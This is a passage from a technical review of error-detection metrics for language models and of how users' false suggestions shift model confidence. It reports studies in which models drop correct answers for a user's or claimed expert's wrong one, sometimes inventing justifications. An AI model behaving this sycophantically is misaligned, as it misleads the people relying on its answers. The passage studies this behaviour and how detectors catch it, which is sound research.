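$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose each of the four wrong answers in the test set is replaced by three that are neighbours in the ranking, so that there are now 12 wrong answers and 6 right ones. B's AUROC is still 0.79 (57 of 72 pairs) and its FPR95 is still 0.33. Its AUPR rises from 0.65 to 0.80, although the detector is no better than before, because the AUPR expected by chance rises from 0.40 to 0.67. In both cases, B's AUPR is about 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

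Pressure on the model changes the base rate in just this way. In the film-review test by Shangguan and colleagues, Llama-2-7B's error rate, and with it the chance level of AUPR, went from about 0.07 to 0.64. A detector whose AUPR went from 0.30 to 0.64 under pressure would look twice as good, but would have fallen to chance. (AUROC and FPR95 stay put only if the new errors get scores like those of the old ones. Whether they do is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

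The same problem affects comparisons between datasets. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests of detecting image classifiers' mistakes, the AUROC was 0.97 for handwritten digits and 0.87 for CIFAR-100. But the AUPR for finding errors was lower for digits (0.48) than for CIFAR-100 (0.62), because the digit classifier got only 1.7% of images wrong, compared with 21% for the CIFAR-100 classifier. One remedy is to fix the base rate, as *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) does by using one unfamiliar example for every five familiar ones in every experiment. Studies that don't fix the base rate should at least report it next to the AUPR.

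Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing domains because they consider it less sensitive than AUPR and FPR95 to the ratio of right to wrong answers. They are correct about AUPR, but FPR95 doesn't depend on the ratio either, apart from sampling noise.

There is still an argument for AUPR when errors are rare. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, looked for false details in biographies written by ChatGPT. They split the text into 18,785 short units, of which 15% were hallucinated. Many of the rest were prepositions and other words that nobody would suspect, and a detector gets credit in AUROC for ranking those low. AUPR doesn't count true negatives, which is why the team considers it useful here. Using probabilities from Llama3-8B, three scores tied at an AUROC of 0.57:

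| Score | AUROC | AUPR (chance 0.15) | Best F1 | Recall at best F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative log-probability | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

Claim-conditioned probability compares the chosen token only with alternatives that would confirm or contradict it, which removes some of the uncertainty about wording. Its AUPR is clearly the highest of the three, but its F1, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, is the lowest, and it reaches its best F1 by flagging everything. So it probably does better among the units it ranks as most suspicious, but loses that advantage when the threshold has to catch most of the errors.

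*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects the general claim that AUPR is the better metric when one class is rare. It also warns that AUPR can unduly favor improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. In a test that mixes neutral and pressured prompts, the pressured prompts produce more wrong answers, which are the positives here, so choosing a detector by AUPR would tend to favor one that does well under pressure. A researcher may want this, but reporting the two groups separately makes that preference visible.

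### The effect of the positive class

A researcher can also treat correct answers as the positive class and use confidence as the score. AUROC doesn't change, because flipping both the labels and the scores leaves correctly ordered pairs correctly ordered. FPR95 and AUPR change a lot.

With right answers as positives, FPR95 is the share of wrong answers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of the right ones. In the example, this means accepting answers in order, from the least suspicious, until all six right ones are accepted. By then A has accepted one of the four wrong answers, and B has accepted all four because the answer it ranks most suspicious is right.

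| Metric | A, wrong answers positive | B, wrong answers positive | A, right answers positive | B, right answers positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| FPR95 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| AUPR | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

B now has the worse FPR95 and the better AUPR, the reverse of before. The two versions of FPR95 describe opposite ends of the ROC curve. When right answers are the positives, the detector accepts 95% of them and flags the other 5%, so FPR95 is the share of errors it misses at a 5% false-alarm rate. Calculating one version from the other requires the full curve.

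Both conventions are in use. Liang and colleagues treat the familiar images as positives, as does *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022). *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* does the reverse, so its FPR95 is a false-alarm rate in the ordinary sense. Hendrycks and Gimpel avoid the ambiguity by reporting AUPR both ways. For CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of photographs, it was 1.00 after rounding with correct classifications as positives and 0.43 with errors as positives, from the same scores and an AUROC of 0.93. (Chance was 0.95 and 0.05.)

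Among the language-model papers, Yeh and colleagues count hallucinated units as positives. Wang, Zhang and colleagues count correct answers as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of wrong answers accepted when 95% of correct answers are accepted. They compared entropy with CoE-C, their own score based on how the hidden states change from layer to layer, on Qwen1.5-7B's answers to mathematics problems. CoE-C had the better AUROC (0.772 against 0.723) and AUPR (0.582 against 0.561), but entropy had the better FPR95 (0.740 against 0.784). With 5% of correct answers wrongly flagged, entropy caught about 26% of the wrong answers and CoE-C about 22%, so neither would be much use at that threshold.

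*D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the metrics for "positive" and "negative" samples without saying whether right or wrong answers are the positives, but its results suggest that right answers are. On Belebele, a set of 900 reading-comprehension questions, maximum token probability from Llama3.1-8B has an AUROC of only 0.570 but an AUPR of 0.926. An AUPR that high with such weak ranking requires positives to be very common. Every FPR95 value the paper reports for that model on those questions is also a multiple of 1/71, which fits 71 wrong answers out of 900. If that count is right, random guessing would get an AUPR of about 0.92, almost the same as the reported score.

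### Ties, small test sets and AUROC below 0.5

A threshold can't separate answers with the same score. Ties are rare for perplexity but common for scores with few possible values, such as a confidence that the model states in round numbers. If B gave the same score to the answers in places 4, 5 and 6, its AUROC would still be 0.79 if each tie counted as half a correctly ordered pair. Ding and colleagues' formula counts only strictly higher scores, so it would give 0.75. For a detector that gives every answer the same score, their formula gives 0 instead of 0.5.

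All three metrics are noisy on small test sets. Of the 210 ways to place four wrong answers in a ranking of ten, 18 give an AUROC of 0.79 or more, so a random ranking would do at least as well as A and B about one time in twelve. A random ranking of a set this small also has an average AUPR of 0.53 and an average FPR95 of 0.80, compared with 0.40 and 0.95 for a large set with the same share of wrong answers. A's FPR95 of 0.83 is therefore slightly worse than that average.

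With fewer than 20 wrong answers, catching at least 95% means catching all of them, so FPR95 depends on the wrong answer that the detector scores as least suspicious. Ding and colleagues instead choose the threshold where recall is nearest to 95%, which allows the detector to miss one when there are 11 to 19 wrong answers. With exactly ten, recalls of 90% and 100% are equally near, and their definition doesn't specify which to use.

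A bootstrap interval shows how much a result depends on the particular answers in the test set. The researcher repeatedly draws a new set of the same size from the original, with replacement, and recomputes the metric each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports such intervals for probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. One type of probe had an AUROC of 0.818 on a set of 54 examples, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.93. On a different task with 2,984 examples, the same type had an AUROC of 0.686, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.70.

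Tests of sycophancy often use several versions of the same question. The results for those versions aren't independent, so it makes sense to resample whole questions rather than single answers. When two detectors are compared on the same answers, it is better to bootstrap the difference between their scores than to check whether their separate confidence intervals overlap.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to look less suspicious than right ones. Ding and colleagues report 0.439 for maximum token probability with Llama2-7B on Belebele, and similar values for perplexity and entropy. With 900 questions, a random score would very rarely have an AUROC this low, so the result is probably not noise. Reversing the score would give 0.561, but choosing the direction after seeing the labels isn't legitimate, so the reversed score would need testing on new answers. Checking for a coding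 mistake first also helps, because some of these scores rise with confidence and others fall.

### Grading at one threshold

AUROC covers every threshold, including those where a monitor raises false alarms on a tenth of all right answers and may be useless. An alternative is to report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, which is the share of errors the detector catches if it may flag only one right answer in a hundred. In the ten-answer example, that limit allows no false alarms, so A catches three of the four wrong answers and B catches none.

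Bajwa and Poesio report this figure alongside AUROC. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to recognise replies that agree with a user's false claim, then tested them on 1,000 scripted replies, half of them sycophantic, to claims about arithmetic. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.879 but caught only 20.0% of the sycophantic replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Another had nearly the same AUROC, 0.861, but caught only 5.0% at the same false-alarm rate.

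This figure is reliable only when the test set has many correct answers. With 500 of them, a 1% false-alarm rate allows five false alarms, so the threshold depends on the handful of correct answers that look most suspicious. Bajwa and Poesio don't report the figure for sets with fewer than 100 correct answers, where a single false alarm would exceed 1%.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, fix the threshold at 0.5. Their detectors are small language models that mark the faulty tokens in a solution to a mathematics problem, and the main measure is F1. This doesn't work for a solution without errors, because recall would be zero divided by zero. For those solutions, they treat sound tokens as the positive class and report the share that the detector does not flag. Both measures are necessary. On one benchmark, the smallest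 model flagged very little before training, so it scored 98.94% on error-free solutions but only 9.86% on faulty ones. After training, it scored 94.83% and 63.64%.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR don't measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The three metrics stay the same if we square every score, take its logarithm or apply any other function that preserves the order of the scores.

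Suppose detector A ranks answers by the model's confidence, which runs from 0.90 for the most suspicious answer to 0.99 for the least. The model is right 60% of the time, so it is badly overconfident, but A's metrics would be the same if the confidences ran from 0.1 to 0.9 in the same order. If the model instead gave every answer a confidence of 0.60, it would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

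Hendrycks and Gimpel found something similar with a network that classifies handwritten digits. When they fed it random noise, its average confidence was 91%. Its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so the AUROC for separating digits from noise was 0.90. They also report that the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on images it got wrong was 80%. This doesn't by itself show that the classifier is poorly calibrated. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence is calibrated, but its average confidence on its mistakes is also 95%.

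For perplexity and entropy, calibration isn't defined until someone maps the scores to probabilities, but a similar problem arises when a detector needs a threshold. If pressure lowered every answer's suspicion score by 0.2, AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR for the pressured prompts would not change, but a threshold chosen on neutral prompts would catch fewer errors. To test whether a detector would work in use, a study has to choose the threshold on one set of prompts, then report the errors caught and the false alarms on a second set with more pressure.

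## How well do these scores find errors when nobody pushes the model?

Maximum token probability, perplexity and token entropy are usually slightly better than chance at finding errors on neutral prompts. In the two broadest comparisons discussed here, their typical AUROC is between 0.55 and 0.66, depending on the task.

### Seven models and four kinds of task

In 2024, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested all three scores with all three metrics on seven open models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-72B and Mistral-7B. The questions covered mathematics (school word problems and competition problems), reasoning (common sense and applying theorems), knowledge (exam questions from 57 subjects) and reading comprehension. The models reasoned step by step, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

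The table gives AUROC / FPR95 / AUPR, averaged over the seven models. The last column is CoE-C, the team's own score.

| Task | Maximum token probability | Perplexity | Entropy | CoE-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.650 / 0.814 / 0.564 | 0.653 / 0.805 / 0.565 | 0.661 / 0.798 / 0.570 | 0.752 / 0.726 / 0.634 |
| Reasoning | 0.546 / 0.932 / 0.504 | 0.550 / 0.929 / 0.507 | 0.552 / 0.929 / 0.505 | 0.635 / 0.880 / 0.575 |
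| Knowledge | 0.545 / 0.930 / 0.645 | 0.548 / 0.928 / 0.649 | 0.549 / 0.919 / 0.647 | 0.639 / 0.852 / 0.708 |
| Reading | 0.583 / 0.904 / 0.797 | 0.587 / 0.907 / 0.799 | 0.590 / 0.891 / 0.798 | 0.650 / 0.839 / 0.829 |

FPR95 here treats right answers as the positive class. It shows that when entropy flags 5% of the right answers, it catches about 20% of the wrong ones in mathematics and about 8% on the knowledge questions. Flagging 5% of answers at random would catch 5% of the wrong ones.

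Entropy's AUROC also varied widely by model and task, from 0.461 (Llama3-70B on knowledge) to 0.776 (Qwen2-72B on reading), and it was below 0.5 in five of the 28 combinations. Entropy didn't reliably work better on larger models. On the knowledge questions, its AUROC rose from 0.578 with Qwen2-7B to 0.661 with Qwen2-72B, but fell from 0.501 with Llama3-8B to 0.461 with Llama3-70B.

The metrics give nearly the same ranking of the three scores. Entropy has the best AUROC in every domain, followed by perplexity and then maximum token probability. Entropy also has the best FPR95 in every domain, although in reasoning it ties with perplexity after rounding. Perplexity has the best AUPR in three of the four domains, but its lead is less than 0.002 each time, which is too little to base a choice on.

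The metrics disagree more once the other baselines are included. In reading comprehension, the best baseline by AUROC is EigenScore, which measures how far several sampled answers spread out in the model's internal representation. By FPR95 it is entropy. By AUPR it seems to be a method that makes small random changes to the prompt and checks whether five answers agree. (The printed averages instead put length-normalised entropy first, with an AUPR of 0.833, but its results for the seven models average only 0.776, so the printed figure is probably a mistake.)

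### A score from the hidden states

CoE-C, short for the complex version of "chain of embedding", ignores the output probabilities. It uses the hidden states, the vectors that the model computes at each layer for each token. Averaging these vectors over the tokens of the answer gives one vector per layer, and together the vectors trace a path from the first layer to the last. For each step along the path, the method measures the distance $M_l$ between neighbouring vectors and the angle $A_l$ between them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that correct answers tended to have longer steps and smaller angles, relative to the distance $M_{0,L}$ and angle $A_{0,L}$ between the two ends of the path. The simpler version of the score, CoE-R, subtracts one from the other:

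$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_l}{M_{0,L}} - \frac{A_l}{A_{0,L}}\right)$$

A higher value suggests a correct answer. CoE-C instead treats each step as a point in the plane, at distance $M_l$ from the origin in direction $A_l$. The score is the distance from the origin to the average of these points, which makes it less sensitive to a single abnormal step. On Qwen1.5-7B's mathematics answers, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.384, while CoE-C had 0.772.

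Neither version needs labelled answers, unlike a trained probe. The team also tested a probe called ITI, which other researchers had trained on TruthfulQA. With Llama3-8B, ITI had an AUROC of 0.835 on TruthfulQA but only 0.475 on school mathematics, while CoE-C had 0.747 on TruthfulQA and 0.712 on mathematics. The hidden states seem to contain information about errors that the output probabilities don't show, but the improvement is moderate. Even in mathematics, CoE-C misses 73% of the wrong answers when it flags 5% of the right ones.

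### Newer results on short answers

*Uncertainty-Aware Fusion* (Dey, Merugu and Kaveri, 2025) tested perplexity on TruthfulQA's 817 questions in multiple-choice form. It compared perplexity with semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning between sampled answers, and HaloScope, a detector built from the hidden states of unlabelled answers. The table shows AUROC.

| Model | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | HaloScope |
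| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| OPT-13B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B (version 3) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Perplexity did no better than chance at detecting hallucinations from Mistral, the most accurate model in the test. Dey and colleagues' conclusion that uncertainty methods are effective at detecting hallucinations is therefore generous to perplexity. Evidently, a more accurate model can still make errors that look as confident as its correct answers.

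They then used the scores to choose between answers from different models, weighting each model's accuracy by its confidence. On TruthfulQA, the combination was right 56.5% of the time with perplexity and 51.3% with semantic entropy, even though semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for four of the six models. They blame the lower accuracy on semantic entropy's limited ability to detect hallucinations, which doesn't fit their AUROC results. A more likely explanation is that AUROC only measures how well a score ranks one model's answers, while choosing between models also requires scores on comparable scales.

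Villani and colleagues ran a much larger test, collecting 500 answers from each of ten models on each of eight question sets, for 80 combinations of model and question set. Six of the models have open weights and 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the other four are OpenAI models available to them only through an API. Across the 80 combinations, perplexity had a median AUROC of 0.652, with a range of 0.50 to 0.78.

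The token entropies help explain why the figure isn't higher, because they overlap heavily between sound and hallucinated answers. For the share of tokens below a given entropy value, the largest gap between the two groups was typically only 10 percentage points. Many wrong answers therefore have token entropies similar to those of right ones.

This study reports the same AUROC for entropy and perplexity, to three decimals, in all 80 combinations, so we can't use it to judge which is better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found small differences between the two even with greedy decoding, and the sampling temperature of 0.7 listed for the API models should make the differences larger. This study's entropy and perplexity results most likely came from the same computation.

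Sampling more answers didn't reliably help. The Calibrated Entropy Score, the team's combination of mean and maximum entropy, needs only one answer, yet it did better than semantic entropy with ten samples in 72% of the comparisons. For GPT-4o-mini, asking the model whether its own answer was true was the best method on six of the eight question sets. Its AUROC on biomedical questions was 0.850, compared with 0.690 for perplexity. But the same method had an AUROC of only 0.404 with Llama-2-13B on DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic.

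### What the entropy peak adds

The Calibrated Entropy Score had a median AUROC of 0.653, compared with 0.652 for perplexity and mean entropy. Comparing the scores within each combination of model and question set gives a typical gain of 0.007. The gain is therefore fairly consistent but very small.

The change in AUROC was larger in some cases. It rose from 0.687 to 0.723 for Falcon-7B on arithmetic word problems and from 0.639 to 0.674 for Llama-2-13B on conversational questions, but fell from 0.749 to 0.726 for GPT-4.1-nano on school mathematics. The standard errors for single combinations of model and task are mostly between 0.02 and 0.08, so each of these examples is weak evidence on its own.

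Villani and colleagues report that the overall gain is statistically significant. Their test treats the 80 pairs of model and question set as independent, but the pairs share ten models and eight question sets, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. They also tried 44 ways of combining the mean, median, maximum and quartiles of the entropies, and the geometric mean of the mean and maximum had the best average rank. They chose the best method and measured its performance on the same data, which tends to make it look better than it is.

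The calibration seems to contribute very little. The reference tokens come from sound answers, but replacing half of them with hallucinated ones changed the median AUROC by only 0.0002. The reference data mainly puts the mean and the maximum on a common scale. Any improvement probably comes from the maximum.

### Errors that look confident

Villani and colleagues acknowledge that no test based on entropy can work if right and wrong answers have the same entropies, which they say can happen when a model is trained on incorrect data. Common misconceptions could have this effect, because the false claim may appear many times in the training data. This may be why perplexity failed for Mistral on TruthfulQA, which is built around such misconceptions.

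However, perplexity also does little better than chance on some ordinary factual questions. On NQ-Open, which contains questions that people typed into a search engine, its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.57 for the six open models. Mistral's was 0.504, about the same as on TruthfulQA, but it reached 0.722 on TriviaQA. A model's AUROC is therefore of little use unless we know which questions it was measured on.

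The scores found errors better in the GPT models' answers on NQ-Open, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.72. The gap was wider in school mathematics, where perplexity was at chance for Llama-3.2-1B (0.501) and Falcon-7B (0.502) but reached 0.756 for GPT-4.1. This fits the idea that weak models are often confidently wrong, but part of the gap could come from the labels. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-4.1-nano labelled the open models' answers and GPT-5.4 labelled the API models' answers.

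Very short answers are also a problem. According to the theory behind the Calibrated Entropy Score, detection improves as answers get longer. Villani and colleagues warn that their method loses power below ten tokens, and the name of a city is usually much shorter than that.

### Wrong labels and long answers

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels used to mark answers right or wrong. Exact matching, which the 2024 comparison used, can mark a correct answer as wrong because of its format. A language model acting as judge is more flexible but also makes mistakes. Villani and colleagues put the usual accuracy of such judges at 80 to 90%.

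The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's score. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, and $b$ the share of answers labelled right that really are right. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

In a typical combination in the study, 27% of the answers were hallucinated. If the judge mislabels 10% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, $a$ is about 0.77 and $b$ about 0.96, so a true AUROC of 0.71 would be measured as 0.65. If it mislabels 20% of each, a true AUROC of 0.80 would also be measured as 0.65. The scores could be noticeably better at finding errors than the published figures indicate.

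Villani and colleagues tested noisy labels and found that they had almost no effect. But they changed only the labels of the reference answers, not the ones used for grading. Their result shows that the method doesn't need accurate reference labels, but it doesn't show that the method's AUROC is accurate.

Labelling errors can also make a detector look better than it is, if the errors correlate with its score. For example, if a judge tends to mark long answers wrong, any score that rises with length will look better at finding errors. Length matters even with perfect labels. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Progress* that many uncertainty scores correlate with the number of tokens and that length alone is a surprisingly competitive detector, so Villani and colleagues included length as a baseline.

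In Villani and colleagues' own test, length did much worse than perplexity, with a median AUROC of 0.562 against 0.652. It was still the best of the seven methods in 11 of the 80 combinations. The answers in that test were short, limited to 128 or 256 tokens. The 2024 comparison allowed up to 2,048 tokens but had no length baseline. Vashurin and colleagues found that longer mathematics solutions are more often wrong, so some of the AUROC in mathematics could reflect length.

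### Benchmarks that give away the answer

The most serious criticism of published results is that detectors can score well on some benchmarks without measuring the model's uncertainty. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined 22 detection methods on six benchmarks. In four of the benchmarks, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a detector can do well by picking up differences in wording.

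To measure this, they built a baseline that uses only word overlap between the correct and the hallucinated answer and never consults the model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. On the two benchmarks without answers in the prompt, it was at chance. (As printed, the formula gives one number for each pair of answers, so the results must rely on some further step to tell the two answers apart.)

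On the four benchmarks with supplied answers, the baseline's results explained 81% of the variation in the detectors' AUROC, compared with 8% on the other two. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that supplying the answers inflates AUROC by up to 0.43, enough to make a detector that performs at chance look excellent.

The criticism applies less to the studies above. Their models produced or selected their own answers, so the wording of a supplied pair can't explain the results in the same way. Two AUROCs for "TruthfulQA" may therefore describe different tasks. Dey and colleagues scored a model's choice on each of 817 questions, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu scored 1,634 supplied answers, half of them false. The perplexity of a supplied answer measures how predictable someone else's sentence is, and a familiar misconception can be more predictable than a careful correction.

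On HaluBench, one of the two benchmarks without supplied answers, every method that learns without labels was close to chance, including HaloScope, which had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 in Dey and colleagues' test. Two probes trained on labelled hidden states reached about 0.91. On RAGTruth, whose answers are based on retrieved documents, all the methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance. One of the methods tested, DRIFT-logp, is a classifier trained on entropy and on the average, minimum, variance and trend of the token log-probabilities. If it is among the 22, even a trained combination of output probabilities was not significantly better than chance on RAGTruth.

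Uncertainty scores could still be useful despite the RAGTruth results. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 answers and tested on a fifth of them. With about 100 test answers, a random score would have an AUROC between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of cases, so the test could easily miss a detector with a true AUROC of 0.60. The expert labels are also for answers that older models wrote. The study's main model, Llama-3.3-70B, was therefore probably reading those answers, and its internal states would reflect how it reacted to another model's text. Averaging over a whole reply may also have hidden the signal that Snel and Oh found at the first hallucinated token in the same corpus.

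## How does a user's wrong suggestion change the model's confidence?

A wrong suggestion from the user usually raises the probability of the suggested answer and lowers that of the right one. The size of the shift differs greatly between models. In one test, an authoritative false claim raised the average probability of the claimed answer by 0.69 in GPT-4 but by only 0.02 in GPT-4.1. Models switch to the suggested answer more often when they were initially unsure, though they also abandon many answers in which they had high confidence.

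### Firmer wording, authority and argument

Several studies vary the pressure in the prompt but record only whether the answer changes. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on false or controversial claims, such as conspiracy theories and medical misconceptions, in English, French and Spanish. It presented the claims in three tones: unsure (asking whether the claim could be true), confident (saying that many people seemed to agree with it) and very confident (stating it as the user's firm belief). A reply counted as correct if at least two of three language models acting as judges found that it rejected the claim or expressed uncertainty. Ten of the 17 models were significantly sensitive to the tone, and the more confident messages lowered their accuracy by up to 15%.

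The three wordings differ in more than how confident the user sounds, since the confident version appeals to popularity and the very confident one states the user's own view. The scoring also misses some changes in the model's confidence, because a model that goes from firmly rejecting a claim to calling it uncertain keeps its full score.

In a separate test, Le Jeune and colleagues asked the models questions built from misinformation, such as satirical news articles. Telling the models to be brief made 11 of the 17 significantly worse at resisting the false content, with accuracy falling by up to 20%. Studies of confidence often ask for short answers because these are easier to score, so such studies may overstate how easily a model accepts a false claim in a normal conversation.

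Giving a reason for the wrong answer can lower accuracy much more than stating it more firmly, but the effect depends on the reason. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, gave models from eight companies counterintuitive probability problems and added a wrong answer as the user's opinion. They ran the models with and without step-by-step reasoning, four times per problem. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, relative to the same model's accuracy without the suggestion.

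| What the user adds | Relative fall in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| A wrong answer alone | 11% |
| The same answer with a fallacious argument by the researchers | 7% |
| A wrong answer with the argument another model gave for it | 34% |

The difference between 11% and 7% is probably noise. The set has only 20 of these problems and the average accuracy without a suggestion was 0.59, so the difference amounts to about half a problem. The 34% is much less likely to be noise, but the argument may not be the only cause, because the wrong answer also changed. The researchers chose the answer that human intuition would suggest in the first two tests, but in the third they took it from the most accurate model that had failed the problem. An answer that misled one strong model may mislead others even without an argument.

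Every model lost some accuracy, and step-by-step reasoning did not clearly reduce the loss. Induction strength therefore doesn't vary along a single scale, although the steady fall with each invented detail in Shangguan and colleagues' reviews might suggest that it does.

A wrong suggestion usually has more influence when it is attributed to an expert. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on about 3,100 questions with known answers. They compared suggestions worded "I think the answer might be" with suggestions attributed to a Stanford professor. Errors that follow the professor's suggestion are induced errors but not strictly sycophantic hallucinations, because the view isn't the user's own. When Qwen-2.5-7B answered directly, it changed 38% of its correct answers to the user's suggestion and 84% to the professor's. For Llama-3.1-8B,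 both figures were about 51% when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step, they were 25% for the user's suggestion and 18% for the professor's.

### The probabilities before and after a false claim

Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni measured the shift in probability directly in *PARROT*. They asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 subjects, first neutrally and then with a confident false claim from a self-described expert. On medical questions, for example, the user claims to be an experienced physician and names a wrong option that the researchers picked at random. A model's confidence in an option is the probability it gives that option's letter when it states its final answer, after temperature scaling.

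| Model | Accuracy, neutral → pressured | Gave the claimed answer | Change in probability of right answer | Change in probability of claimed answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 44.0% → 3.5% | 94.0% | −0.33 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 72.1% → 18.4% | 80.3% | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 62.2% → 25.4% | 69.4% | −0.36 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 80.6% → 50.2% | 44.0% | −0.17 | +0.31 |
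| Qwen 2.5-14B | 67.0% → 49.8% | 35.9% | −0.17 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 76.0% → 70.5% | 16.1% | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% → 76.0% | 10.2% | −0.01 | +0.02 |

The claimed answer gains more probability than the right answer loses because the other two options also lose some. These changes are averages over all the questions, so they combine large jumps where the model switched to the claimed answer with small changes where it didn't. On the 698 questions where GPT-4 switched from the right answer to the claimed one, the claimed answer's probability rose by 0.918 on average. Its average probability before the claim was therefore at most 0.082, so on most of these questions GPT-4 had initially given the claimed answer little probability.

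GPT-4 also ended up more confident in its wrong answers (94.8%) than in its correct ones (86.9%), according to Çelebi and colleagues. Its confidence on smaller groups of questions can be worked out from a breakdown of calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. When every answer in a group is right, this error is 1 minus the average confidence. By this calculation, GPT-4's confidence fell from about 98% to 91% on the 238 questions where it kept the right answer. On the 698 where it gave up the right answer, its confidence had started lower, at about 90%, though that is still high.

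In the same breakdown, GPT-4's reported calibration error falls from 0.102 to 0.044 when it adopts the claimed answer. Çelebi and colleagues warn that this fall reflects overconfidence in wrong answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, the usual calibration error equals the average confidence, so 0.044 would mean that GPT-4 was only 4% confident in answers it had just given. The figure seems to measure the distance from full confidence instead, which would put GPT-4's confidence at about 96%.

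The results for stronger models are less certain. Six of the 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, have no confidence figures in the main results, though an appendix gives GPT-5's average shift as about zero. Another appendix table lists GPT-4.1's largest rise in confidence for any claimed answer as 0.21. That is hard to reconcile with the 31 questions where it switched from a right answer to the claimed one. It had been about 93% confident in those right answers, so the claimed answer would normally need a much larger rise to overtake them. The general pattern, that confidence shifts little in models that rarely switch to the claimed answer, is more reliable than these details.

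### Confidence that builds up during the answer

PARROT prompts the model for an explanation as well as a final answer. If the model writes the explanation first, as the order of the two fields suggests, its confidence in its answer letter partly reflects the argument it has just written. In one example, GPT-4 defers to the user's expertise in abstract algebra and invents a justification for the wrong option, which makes that option's letter easy to predict. A confidence of 95% after such a justification doesn't show that the model was equally confident when it began to reply.

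Feng and colleagues followed this process in three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared the logit of the answer that the model gives without pressure, $t_u$, with that of the answer it gives under pressure, $t_s$:

$$\Delta L = \text{logit}(t_u) - \text{logit}(t_s)$$

This difference equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is positive when the model favors its original answer and negative when it favors the suggestion. The team trained a tuned lens, which turns hidden states into predictions about the next token, so that they could measure the log-odds at the middle layers as well as the last.

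In Qwen-2.5-7B, the last layer already favored the suggested answer before the model had written anything. An instruction to reason step by step weakened this preference even before the reasoning began. The team then cut each chain of reasoning into ten equal parts and measured $\Delta L$ along the way. In replies where the model gave in to the user both with and without reasoning, the preference for the suggestion grew as the reasoning went on. In other replies, the preference shifted from the model's original answer to the user's, or the reverse.

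Some of this drift arises because the team grouped the replies by final answer, so a group that ends on the user's answer must end with a negative $\Delta L$. The starting points are more informative because they show that some models favor the right answer at the start of a reply and lose that preference while writing. A score taken only at the final answer would miss this change.

### Confident errors from a misleading passage

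False information can also reach the model in a document. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two datasets that include supporting passages. They used GPT-4.1 mini to write plausible passages that pointed to a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9b (built mainly for Arabic) then answered each question 15 times with no passage, with a correct one and with a misleading one.

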